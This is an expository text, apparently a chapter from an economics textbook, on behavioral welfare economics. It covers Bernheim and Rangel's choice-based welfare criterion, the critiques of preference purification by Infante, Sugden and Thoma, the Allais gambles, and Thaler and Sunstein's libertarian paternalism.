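An economist who counts both of Norma's choices can't say whether salad or pizza is better for her. But if she turns down a stale sandwich whenever salad or pizza is available, both in the morning and at noon, the economist can say that either one is better for her than the sandwich. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) builds a general method on comparisons like this. The method ranks options where a person's choices agree, leaves them unranked where the choices conflict, and doesn't require knowing the person's underlying preferences.

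### When one option ranks above another

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a "generalized choice situation," written (X, d). X is the set of options, and d, the "ancillary condition," is much like Salant and Rubinstein's frame. They then define a relation called P*:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts.

The person may sometimes choose a third option instead of x, as long as they never choose y when x is available.

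Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating options from ancillary conditions by asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. "Ordered by Norma at noon" stops being true of a lunch if a planner orders it for her, so the time of ordering is an ancillary condition. Without some such distinction, every feature of a decision would become part of the options, so no option would appear in two different situations and a planner could learn nothing from people's choices.

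Suppose Rosa is choosing among three washing machines, and the shop can use either of two labels. The table gives her choice from each set of machines.

| Machines available | Label gives yearly running cost | Label gives energy per wash |
|---|---|---|
| Alba and Brio | Alba | Brio |
| Alba and Costa | Alba | Alba |
| Brio and Costa | Brio | Brio |
| All three | Alba | Brio |

Rosa never takes the Costa when she could have another machine, so P* ranks both the Alba and the Brio above the Costa. Her choice between the Alba and the Brio depends on the label, so P* does not rank one above the other.

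Now suppose the Brio has a smaller drum. It uses less energy per wash but needs more washes, so it costs more to run over a year. After reading the energy label, Rosa tells the shop assistant that the Brio will be cheaper to run. The economist now has a reason to exclude the choices she made with that label. The remaining choices are all in the middle column, and they give a complete ranking: Alba, then Brio, then Costa.

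### Why P* has no cycles

Bernheim and Rangel's method can find a best stamp even for the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it also uses her choice when all three are available. If she takes A, she has chosen A while C was available, so C P* A is false. A P* B and B P* C can still be true, and A is the best of the three.

Suppose P* ran in a circle through any number of options, and all of them were on one menu. Each option would have another beside it that rules it out, so the person could not choose anything. A cycle is therefore impossible if every finite set of options appears in at least one situation that counts and the person always chooses something. Neither assumption requires the choices to be consistent. P* need not be transitive, since A and C remain unranked in the example, but because it has no cycles, every finite menu has at least one option with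 nothing else on the menu ranked above it.

### Never overruling a choice

P* ranks one machine above another only if Rosa never picks the second when both are on the menu in a situation that counts. So if she picks the Brio in such a situation, P* cannot rank any other machine on that menu above it. In this sense P* never overrules a choice. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion with this property makes fewer comparisons. An economist who ranks the Alba above the Brio while the energy-label choices still count has to say that Rosa was wrong to choose the Brio over the Alba.

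P* may not narrow a menu to one best option, and the options it keeps can include some that the person did not choose from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. P* allows that taking nothing might be best, because the shopper chose it from the full display, or that strawberry might be best, because the shopper chose it from every simpler, two-flavor display.

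This rule also means that changing only the frame can't be a clear improvement as long as choices from both frames count. So an economist who wants the shop to switch to yearly-cost labels must first give a reason to exclude some of Rosa's choices.

### From one value to a range

The same reasoning turns measures of welfare into intervals. In the mug experiment, the median value was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. If these were one woman's values in two frames, she would take the mug over any sum below $3.12 in either frame, and any sum above $7.12 over the mug. Having the mug is therefore worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. If an official takes her mug, she is better off if he pays her $8 and worse off if he pays her $2. If he pays her $5, P* does not rank having the money against having the mug.

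Economists call the sum that makes up for a change its compensating variation. Bernheim and Rangel replace this single number with two: the sum above which the person is clearly better off, here $7.12, and the sum below which the person is clearly worse off, here $3.12. Excluding a frame can narrow the gap between them. If the frame makes no difference, the two numbers are the same and the result matches standard welfare economics. They also prove that small inconsistencies cause only small departures from the standard result.

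### Deciding which choices count

How many options P* can rank depends on which choices the economist excludes. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices in which the person misperceived the options. In their example, someone chooses x after hearing the alternatives described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person could not read the written part, so the first choice is the better guide.

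They are less happy with a rule that follows whatever the person usually chooses. An analyst can invent any number of slightly different frames, so it is unclear what to count. A rare frame may also be the only one that makes the options clear. Asking Norma which of her choices should count does not help much, since her answer may also change between morning and noon. The economist could ask which answer should count, but would then need another question to settle that, and so on.

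In 2016 Bernheim set out a more exact test for a mistaken choice, with two conditions:

1. The person's understanding of the options or their results conflicts with information the person has. Bernheim calls this "characterization failure."
2. The person would choose a different option from the same set in a situation without this failure.

Norma meets the first condition when she takes the yellow box because she misremembers what is in it. She meets the second if she takes the red box after looking inside both. The second condition rules out cases where she made the right choice for the wrong reason. Her later remarks can also help identify a mistake. If she says "I thought there were bananas in this box", she identifies the error, but if she says "I would have been happier with apples", she may only have changed her mind.

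Different choices under two frames are therefore not enough to show that people made a mistake. Before correcting for the theater's fee, an economist applying this test would also need evidence that customers had overlooked or misunderstood the fee.

The test can work even where nobody knows the true odds, because the economist doesn't have to estimate them. Suppose Norma will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics exam. She recalls passing 70% of her earlier science tests, but she passed 90%. After a reminder, she will pay $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, Bernheim would exclude the $60 answer and count the $80 one. At a price of $70, her faulty memory would have led her to turn the ticket down, costing her $10.

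Bernheim used the same idea with Ambuehl and Lusardi to study financial education. They asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Someone who would pay $18 for the promise but only $14 for the growing investment might turn down the growing investment at $16, losing $2 of value. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers have grounds to trust the $18. The lessons improved people's knowledge and pushed their valuations in the expected direction, but did not increase overall welfare. People responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and adjusted their valuations indiscriminately.

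### Preferences made on the spot

In their joint paper, Bernheim and Rangel took no position on whether people have true preferences. By 2016 Bernheim thought they probably do not, at least in the sense of a complete ranking that exists before anyone asks for it. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall feeling of how well he is doing. He has to weigh these feelings when he makes a choice or answers a question about his well-being, and the weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind.

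If this is right, two choices can conflict without either being a mistake. Rosa might know exactly what both machines cost to run and still care less about money when she sees no dollar figure. An economist who assumes that she has one true preference must look for an error in one of the choices. Bernheim would count both choices and leave the machines unranked.

This view makes it harder to explain why choices should have more authority than other judgments people make on the spot, such as ratings of their own happiness. Bernheim and Taubinsky answer that people choosing for themselves weigh everything up in order to pick an option, which is also what the planner has to do for them, while people answering a happiness survey weigh things up for a different purpose.

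### When each person chooses only once

To apply P* directly, an economist needs to know what the same person would choose in different frames, but most records show each person choosing only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what an economist can still learn about a group from such records.

Suppose 40% of employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% join when they have to opt out. Anyone who opts in or out has gone against the default. If making an option the default never pushes anyone away from it, the workforce divides as follows.

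| Share of employees | When they must opt in | When they must opt out |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Join | Join |
| 10% | Stay out | Stay out |
| 50% | Stay out | Join |

Half of the employees choose consistently, and 40 out of every 50 of these, or 80%, favor joining. The economist can work this out without knowing which employees are the consistent ones. The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option an employee prefers.
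- The employees who face one default are like those who face the other, as they would be if the firm assigned the defaults at random.
- Employees who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- Nobody would join only when they have to opt in.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults, for example by staying out each time because they are too impatient to save. The fourth fails if some employees are contrary. Without the fourth assumption, the economist can say only that at least 80% of the consistent employees favor joining.

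The other half of the workforce follows the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer. The share of all employees who favor joining could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of this half wants to join, to 90%, if all of them do. Dropping the fourth assumption widens this range to between 30% and 100%. The share is 80% only if the employees who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest, and they may well not. Some may follow it because they don't care much either way.

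Goldin and Reck suggest learning more by making the default easier or harder to resist. Suppose a shorter form raises the share who opt in from 40% to 44% and the share who opt out from 10% to 26%. The share who choose consistently then rises from 50% to 70%. Only a fifth of the newly consistent people (4 of the 20 percentage points) want the pension. This calculation assumes that the shorter form changes nobody's preference and makes nobody less consistent. The preferences of the remaining 30% are still unknown.

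Their data from a large American firm also give reason for caution about extending the result. They estimate that 63.2% of its employees chose consistently and that 77.7% of those favored joining. But in groups where fewer employees chose consistently, those who did were also less likely to favor joining. If this pattern extends to the employees who followed the default, support in the whole workforce was between 49.1% and 77.7%.

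### When the choices give no answer

An interval of $3.12 to $7.12 doesn't help an official decide whether $5 is fair compensation for a mug. Goldin and Reck make a related complaint that Bernheim and Rangel's approach yields no information about people whose choices change with the frame. These are the people an official affects by choosing a frame.

The problem can be severe for choices over time. Bernheim and Rangel apply P* to the model of present bias, with its extra discount β, and prove that plan C′ ranks above plan C″ exactly when W(C′) > U(C″). U is the value the person places on a plan at the start, applying β once to everything in the future. W applies β again for each further period of delay. With daily periods, a β of 0.95 and no ordinary discounting, satisfaction 30 days away has a weight of 0.95 in U but only 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, in W. So if two rewards both arrive in 30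 days, P* ranks one above the other only if it brings more than four times as much satisfaction. This is because the person might lock in the smaller reward today to avoid giving in to a series of temptations along the way, and that choice also counts under P*. Bernheim and Rangel accept that without further exclusions their criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

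Bernheim replies that an interval accurately reflects what the economist doesn't know, and that it is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. With Fradkin and Popov, he studied default contributions to pension plans, where workers behave as if opting out were extremely costly. Economists disagree over whether to count this apparent cost in full. The study found that this choice makes surprisingly little difference, because only workers who opt out bear the cost, and they are mostly the ones for whom it is low.

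This is a fair defense of P* as a way of reporting evidence, but it is less helpful to an official who has to act when the interval is wide. Estimating the probability that each choice is a mistake and calculating an average might narrow the interval, but Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective way to find these probabilities. Treating unusual choices as the likely errors would go wrong if most frames mislead people.

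### The planner's judgment returns

The other way to get more answers is to exclude more choices, but somebody has to decide which. The economist who could not rank the Alba and the Brio made such a decision by ruling out a label. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method requires economists to state these decisions openly, and that anyone who disagrees can put the choices back and see how the results change. Bernheim's test also allows choices to be excluded only because of facts about what the person understood, so an official cannot discount Rosa's choice merely because he thinks she should care more about money.

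This approach improves on declaring one choice the true one, but it still requires value judgments. Somebody has to decide how well a person must understand the options. Rosa might know the running costs but not how the factories that make the machines treat their workers, and whether this matters depends on which consequences are relevant to her choice. Heath raised the same difficulty about Harsanyi's "all relevant information." The line between an option and its frame is also open to dispute. And when almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel would allow a planner to use the choices of similar people instead, which they acknowledge is paternalism.

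Limiting exclusions to misunderstandings is itself a moral position. Bernheim and Taubinsky defend it with Bernheim's reasons for treating Norma as the best judge of her own well-being. They note that others would also exclude sadistic or immoral choices. Their position also requires accepting any well-informed preference that no frame reverses. Bernheim imagines an economist who believes that Norman really prefers salad and that only habit stops him from ordering it. If no setting would lead Norman to choose salad, Bernheim will not accept that salad would make him better off. By the same reasoning, if a woman who grew up without schooling understands what a school offers and turns it down however anyone presents it, P* ranks staying at home above going to school.

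## Whether a consistent preference lies beneath the mistakes

Economists who purify preferences usually hope for more than the partial rankings P* gives. They assume that a person whose choices conflict still has one consistent underlying ranking, which economists can uncover with a good enough account of the person's mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to expect such a ranking to exist.

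### The inner rational agent

Their argument concerns choices that vary with something that seems irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria displays its cake. It runs as follows:

1. A purified preference has to stay the same when the display changes. Otherwise the cafeteria manager couldn't use it to decide which display is better for the customers.
2. It also has to be the customer's own judgment. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want managers to arrange displays for customers' benefit, say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves."
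3. So the customer must be capable of some kind of reasoning that would rank the foods in the same way whatever the display.
4. Psychologists have not described any such reasoning.
5. Economists who purify preferences are therefore assuming, without evidence, that each person contains an "inner rational agent." This agent reasons perfectly but is trapped in a psychological shell, where poor attention, memory and willpower distort its decisions.

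The second premise makes the third necessary. An economist can use prices to rank electricity tariffs for the customer, but not to rank cake and fruit. The economist could rank the two foods by their effect on health, but would then have no need to ask what the customer would have chosen without errors.

In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say in *‘On the Econ within’* that the method treats people as if they had a little person inside the head. They do not accuse anyone of believing that such a person exists. "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

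The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. According to Infante and colleagues, psychologists can explain the cafeteria choices by showing how the display directs attention and how attention affects the weight people give to taste or health. The same mechanism explains both choices, so calling one of them an error adds nothing to the explanation. This doesn't show that neither choice is an error, since the same habits of attention might explain why a child gets one sum right and another wrong. But the rules of arithmetic settle which answer is right, and nobody has produced similar rules for choosing between cake and fruit.

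The missing reasoner might be "System 2," Kahneman's term for slow, reflective thought, as opposed to the fast, automatic "System 1." Infante and colleagues doubt this. System 1 evolved first, so it must have been able to guide behavior without System 2. System 2 came later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty. This gives no reason to expect that System 2 could rank all options consistently by itself.

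Hausman came closer to describing the reasoning in 2012, when he defined a preference as a person's ranking of two options after considering everything they think relevant to the options' value. Sound reasoning about what is better all things considered will not produce cyclical rankings, but Hausman accepts that it may leave some pairs unranked.

### A customer without weaknesses

Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why unranked pairs matter. Joe is an ordinary customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter and would pay slightly extra for it. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but he also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact. On Thaler and Sunstein's account, Joe's real preference is whatever SuperReasoner would choose. Infante and colleagues ask whether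 SuperReasoner's choice would also depend on the display.

He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a formula for this exists. Suppose his reasoning does not settle this and, like Joe, he feels drawn to the food at the front. He has the self-control to resist if he concludes that the other food is better, but he has not concluded this. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by taking the food at the front.

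A gap like this is different from indifference. If SuperReasoner valued the two foods equally, a five-cent discount on the fruit would make him choose it. If he has no ranking, he may still be undecided after the discount.

A gap in Joe's ranking is also a bigger problem for purification than an error. If Joe takes the cake because he thinks it contains no sugar, an economist can correct the belief and see what he chooses. But if his ranking has a gap, correcting every error turns him into SuperReasoner, who still takes whatever is at the front. More data would not help, because there is no preference to discover. A manager who moves the fruit forward for Joe's own good changes what he eats without correcting a mistake.

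Infante and colleagues doubt the reply that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking and would therefore fill any gaps. The usual argument for it is that inconsistent people can be exploited, like the stamp collector who pays for one swap after another. But someone who never swaps anything can't be exploited this way, even though no consistent ranking explains this behavior. And even if SuperReasoner did have to fill the gap, he might do so arbitrarily, as if by tossing a coin. Nobody could find out the result, and it would be odd to call it Joe's preference.

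The example shows that when a choice changes with the display, an economist needs more evidence before calling it a mistake, though the example does not prove that real customers have gaps in their rankings.

### The Allais gambles

The statistician Leonard Savage tried to repair an inconsistency in how he answered two choices between gambles. The economist Maurice Allais had devised the choices, and Savage discussed them in his 1954 book on decision theory. The table gives the prizes in Savage's version, which depend on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

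| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

People choose first between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4. Many choose 1 because they don't want to risk losing a certain $500,000, and then choose 4 because it has the larger prize. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, so an 11% chance seems hardly better than a 10% chance.

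These choices violate expected utility theory. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of v. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. A person could satisfy the theory by choosing either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

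Savage himself had chosen Gambles 1 and 4, which he found intolerable because he had helped develop the theory. He then set out the prizes by ticket. In each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both gambles, so he decided to ignore them. Both choices then came down to whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

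Savage seems to have created a consistent preference rather than discovered one he already had. He simplified the question and consulted his own taste, but Infante and colleagues point out that this only added a third inclination to two that already conflicted, and that he then decided to trust it. Someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could equally well have kept that choice and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage's simplified question also included a guaranteed $500,000, so it may have revived the attraction to certainty that caused the conflict. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

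The example also casts doubt on the formula that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed for correcting patients' survey answers. Under prospect theory, people choose Gambles 1 and 4 because they give unequal weight to equal changes in probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the prize's weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. The formula treats this difference as an error. But people who face the Allais choices are told the probabilities, and Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone who has just heard "1%" believes it is some other number. Although these people choose as if they had false beliefs, their choices are not evidence that they do.

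The same is true of the patient who gave extra weight to a 10% risk of death. She may have understood the risk and minded it more than expected utility theory allows. This is more likely if she gives the same answer after seeing the risk in a picture, and there is then less reason to correct her answer.

### Regret as evidence

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, thinks the focus on the Allais choices is misleading, because some theories of rational choice defend Savage's original answers. His more ordinary example is Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that Joe would prefer fruit to cake without the flaws in his decision making. Because he bases this inference on Joe's actual concerns and regrets, Hausman sees no need for an inner agent who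 weighs everything up.

Infante and colleagues reply by adding details to the story. Their Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. When he is hungry and sees the cake, he decides that this is a time to be spontaneous. Later, no longer hungry, he sees his waistline in the mirror and regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought only enough money for fruit, he might have stood in the cafeteria regretting that he couldn't buy cake. Asking him which setting brings out his true self would not settle the matter, since his answer could also depend on where he is.

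This is a good reply to anyone who relies on a single regret, but it changes Hausman's example. His Joe regrets only the binges, while the critics' Joe would have regrets whether or not he binged. An economist can find out which Joe a real customer resembles by asking him when he is hungry and when he is full, and with and without cake in view. If he wants to stop even as he pays for the cake, Hausman has strong evidence that buying it is a mistake. Jack the smoker, who sought medical help, is a similar case. If the customer's regrets depend on where he is, the critics are right that those regrets do not reveal a settled preference.

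Hausman also suggests finding out what people prefer by offering them options in an unbiased setting. Infante and colleagues answer that it is often unclear which setting is unbiased. For example, people may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one when pricing each separately. Choosing and pricing both seem to be fair ways to ask, but they give different rankings.

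### Consistency without an inner reasoner

One can also define purified preferences without mentioning reasoning. Philosophers distinguish procedural rationality, which means forming attitudes by good reasoning, from structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together. Someone who believes that every train is late today, that she is on a train and that she will arrive on time is structurally irrational, however she formed these beliefs. On a structural account, Joe's purified preferences are those he would have if all his attitudes fitted together and were otherwise as close as possible to his present ones.

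In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) considers it more plausible to see purified preferences in roughly this way, as preferences people ought to have, than as preferences they already have. The structural account therefore avoids the objection that it relies on bad psychology, but it faces another problem, because there may be more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes he must take the fruit to do so, and knows he is free to take it, but intends to take the cake. He could become consistent with a single change, either by switching to the fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. If he has a gym membership and plans to run a marathon, giving up on health would create new conflicts, so the fruit may fit better with the rest of his attitudes. If nothing else in his life settles the question, the structural account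 gives two answers.

Defenders can break such a tie by appealing to the common belief that health is good for people. This is reasonable for someone who, like Hausman, treats preferences as evidence of welfare, because they can use other evidence too. An economist who promises to use only Joe's own judgment cannot do this. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to favor health, but points out that the economist is then measuring something other than what Joe wants.

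### When preferences are less precise than the theory

Thoma grants purifiers that expected utility theory is correct and that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences. She argues that it would still be a fallacy to conclude that economists can measure welfare as if people already had such preferences. Her example is somebody choosing among three flats.

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
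|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If the tenant compares two flats at a time and picks the one with more advantages, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. To make her consistent, an economist has to reverse one of these comparisons, and the choice of which to reverse determines which flat ranks first. If she cares about her commute far more than anything else, D is the right answer, and counting advantages was a mistake. But she may never have decided how much extra commuting an extra room is worth, in which case nothing about her makes any one of the three possible rankings correct.

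Other gaps arise because people want things that have no sharp boundaries. Suppose a series of flats differs only in fittings, each flat very slightly more tasteful than the last. A tenant who wants a tasteful flat may see no relevant difference between any two adjacent flats, although the first is clearly tacky and the last clearly tasteful. A consistent ranking requires a line somewhere, perhaps at a particular door handle, but her taste does not determine where.

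An economist who overlooks gaps in a person's preferences may correct choices that do that person no harm. A tenant who favors one flat on Monday and another on Tuesday isn't acting against her interests unless changing her mind leaves her worse off. Economists' own values may also influence how they fill the gaps. Thoma suspects this happens when advocates of nudging assume customers really want the healthier food. She thinks economists should either accept that some options are unranked or fill the gaps openly, using values subject to democratic control.

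### Bernheim and Rangel's framework

Sugden includes P* among the targets of his inner-agent criticism in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), although P* can leave options unranked and so might seem safe from it. The book also proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel against Sugden in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021).

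She begins with a dilemma for anyone who claims to measure a person's hidden preferences. If these preferences are actual states of mind, everybody who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 is acting against their own better judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what the person would prefer under better conditions, they may have little to do with the person's interests now. For example, someone who already knew every published fact might no longer want to read, but that isn't evidence about how good books are for the rest of us.

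Thoma avoids the dilemma by basing welfare on people's desires for features of options, such as taste, health and low cost. Like Bernheim, she thinks people often combine these desires into a ranking only when they have to choose. If a customer always takes chocolate over licorice, however the shop arranges them, her desires probably clearly favor chocolate. If she takes chocolate or bananas depending on which is at eye level, her desires may not determine a ranking. An economist using P* would rank chocolate above licorice but leave chocolate and bananas unranked, without assuming that an inner agent has ranked everything.

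In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that desires may be as unstable as choices. How much Joe cares about his health can depend on whether he is looking at a cake or a mirror. This is a problem for an economist who wants to derive a ranking from Joe's desires, but less of a problem for P*, which leaves the two foods unranked if Joe's changing desires alter his choice. Sugden concedes that this part of the framework does not rely on an inner rational agent, and that his book was unfair to call it "rather unhelpful."

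Sugden's remaining objection is to excluding choices as mistakes, because this means comparing them with what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. He accepts that comparison for Norma's boxes of fruit but not for the study of financial education. In that study, if people misunderstood compound interest, Bernheim and his coauthors trusted those people's valuation of a fixed sum over their valuation of an equivalent growing investment. Sugden replies that the final payment and the rate of return are two ways to describe the same investment, and that neither is more correct. Ordinary people may not work out the final payment before they say what an investment is worth to them, so there may be no false belief to correct.

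Bernheim's argument is stronger when there is evidence of such a belief. Suppose Norma thinks that $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days will pay $19, because she forgets that the interest also earns interest. It will pay about $24. If she cares about how much money she will receive, she has made a mistake about a fact, even if she has never heard of compound interest. Failing a test on compound interest is weaker evidence, because it does not show what she believed about this investment.

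Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) suggests a further check. Norma might pay to learn the final payment when she sees only the growth rate, but pay nothing to learn the growth rate when she sees only the final payment. This would suggest that the final payment is what she wants to know, which would be a reason to prefer that description. If she would pay for whichever piece of information was missing, Sugden's comparison with two languages would be more convincing.

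Bernheim does not extend this treatment to every inconsistent choice. He thinks talk of "weakness of will" usually reflects a disagreement about what people should aim for. Joe is still expressing a preference when he takes the cake, so Bernheim would exclude the choice only if Joe had misunderstood something about the cake.

Bernheim also does not have to assume that a consistent ranking exists. After excluding the choices that rest on misunderstandings, an economist can test the rest against the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the remaining choices cover every possible menu from a finite set of options and satisfy the axiom, a consistent ranking fits them. Economists rarely observe that many choices, so they usually have to fill in the missing ones with a model, and the answer depends partly on that model.

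Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues more generally that economists should find out why a choice varies with context before deciding whether to correct it, because some causes would justify a correction and others would not. This seems right, and it moves the dispute from whether people in general have hidden preferences to why a particular person chose differently. An economist can investigate a misread label or a misremembered box without a theory of the perfectly rational mind. The critics' argument is strongest when the person has understood everything and still chooses differently, as Joe may do with the cake.

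### Deciding when there may be nothing to find

A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to rank the possible treatments. For such cases, Infante and colleagues suggest treating the correction of preferences as "regularization," which means adjusting untidy data so that a model can use them. They compare it to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker lives at one address. Some real job seekers have two homes and others have none, so the researcher has to assign each of these people one location, without claiming to have discovered where they truly live.

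A doctor could use the formula for correcting survey answers in the same spirit. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the existence of true underlying preferences a controversial assumption, and say their assumptions are the best they can think of when somebody has to decide using "quick and dirty data." On this view, the doctor can say that the treatment follows from a reasonable reading of the patient's answers, but not that it is what the patient really wanted.

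This is more honest, but an arbitrary rule is harder to accept for a decision about an operation than for one about a job seeker's address. In the earlier example, the case for operating depended on whether the correction removed the patient's loss aversion. If the surgeon cannot claim that loss aversion is an error, making the patient's answers fit expected utility theory is a weak reason to remove it.

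## Libertarian paternalism and the claim to serve people's own judgment

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler wanted employers and governments to correct for people's mistakes while leaving everyone free to choose differently. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make those people better off. It is also libertarian if people can easily reject what the planner suggests.

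In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein called the tools of this approach "nudges." In a passage quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016), they define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is arranged that predictably changes behavior "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives." A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting the fruit first in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not, because it removes an option.

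How easy it is to opt out of a policy is a matter of degree. A driver can ignore a seat-belt law and pay the fine, but Sunstein and Thaler do not call the law libertarian if the police enforce it and the fine is large. They say the law approaches libertarianism as the expected fine falls toward zero.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a related principle called asymmetric paternalism. Such a rule helps people who make mistakes and does very little harm to fully rational people. Suppose 1,000 people buy vacuum cleaners from door-to-door sellers, and 100 of them buy on impulse and lose $50 each. A right to cancel within three days saves these buyers $5,000. If the paperwork costs the other 900 buyers $1 each, they lose $900 in total. Banning door-to-door sales would help the same 100 people, but it would cost the others $18,000 if each lost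 $20 by having to shop elsewhere.

A policy can be libertarian without being asymmetric. Sunstein and Thaler imagine a cafeteria that moves its desserts to a separate place, so diners have to get up again to fetch one. Anyone can still have dessert, but diners with no self-control problem also have to make the trip. If most diners have no such problem, the policy mainly inconveniences people who weren't making a mistake.

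### The cafeteria argument

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known argument concerns a cafeteria director who has to decide how to arrange the food. It runs as follows:

1. Customers take more of whatever comes early in the line.
2. The food has to be in some order, so the director can't avoid affecting what people eat.
3. She could choose the order she thinks best for the customers, choose at random, try to make the customers as obese as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own.
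4. Nobody would recommend making them obese or, Sunstein and Thaler assume, choosing at random.
5. The director often can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on the order.
6. She should therefore choose the order she thinks best for them.

There is good evidence that people sometimes have no prior preference for a planner to follow. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study of how much people would pay for safer motor vehicles. The researchers first asked some people about paying £25 and others about paying £75, then moved the amount up or down to find the range each person would consider. For a reduction of 4 in 100,000 in the yearly risk of death, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started at £75 would pay at least £232.

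Sunstein and Thaler also deny that people almost always choose better for themselves than others could. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi showed employees the likely retirement income from three unlabeled investment portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees made this judgment themselves, so it is better evidence of a mistake than an expert's opinion would be.

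### From influence to steering

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that a form of paternalism is inevitable, but the cafeteria argument shows only that the director can't avoid influencing people's choices. By their definition, a paternalist tries to make people better off, which the director doesn't have to do. She could arrange the food so that the line moves quickly, or rotate the dishes so that each comes first equally often. Either method would affect what people eat without requiring her to decide what is good for them.

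It would still be odd for the cafeteria director to ignore an arrangement she knew would help everyone. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of their own university, which made paying for parking out of untaxed income the default for employees. It is hard to think of an employee who would rather pay more tax. Rotation makes more sense when customers disagree about which food is better, or when they have reason to distrust the director.

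An employer can also require everyone to choose instead of setting a default. Sunstein and Thaler object that this is paternalistic toward people who would rather not choose. But they concede that in a sense it is not paternalistic, and they recommend it when planners don't know which option is better.

The argument also applies only where somebody has to make an arrangement. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, but a government doesn't have to put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packs. Sunstein and Thaler accept that some of their proposals go further than an unavoidable choice, such as moving the desserts or requiring employees to see an adviser before they leave a pension plan. To justify these proposals, they have to show that the policy makes people better off, not just that some influence is unavoidable.

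### Whose judgment, and when

In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler described the paternalistic director as choosing what she thinks would make customers best off, "all things considered." In *Nudge*, they said that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Sunstein and Thaler switch between two meanings of this phrase.

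Thaler and Sunstein sometimes use people's "own judgment" to mean what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is a purified preference, and Sugden objects that it assumes an inner rational agent. He also doubts that it is the person's own judgment. In an example from *Nudge*, a man whom Sugden calls Bill eats a high-fat diet for years without warning signs until he has a heart attack. Sugden points out that Bill thought he was eating sensibly. Bill might have eaten less fat if he had been better informed, but he had not judged his diet to be a mistake.

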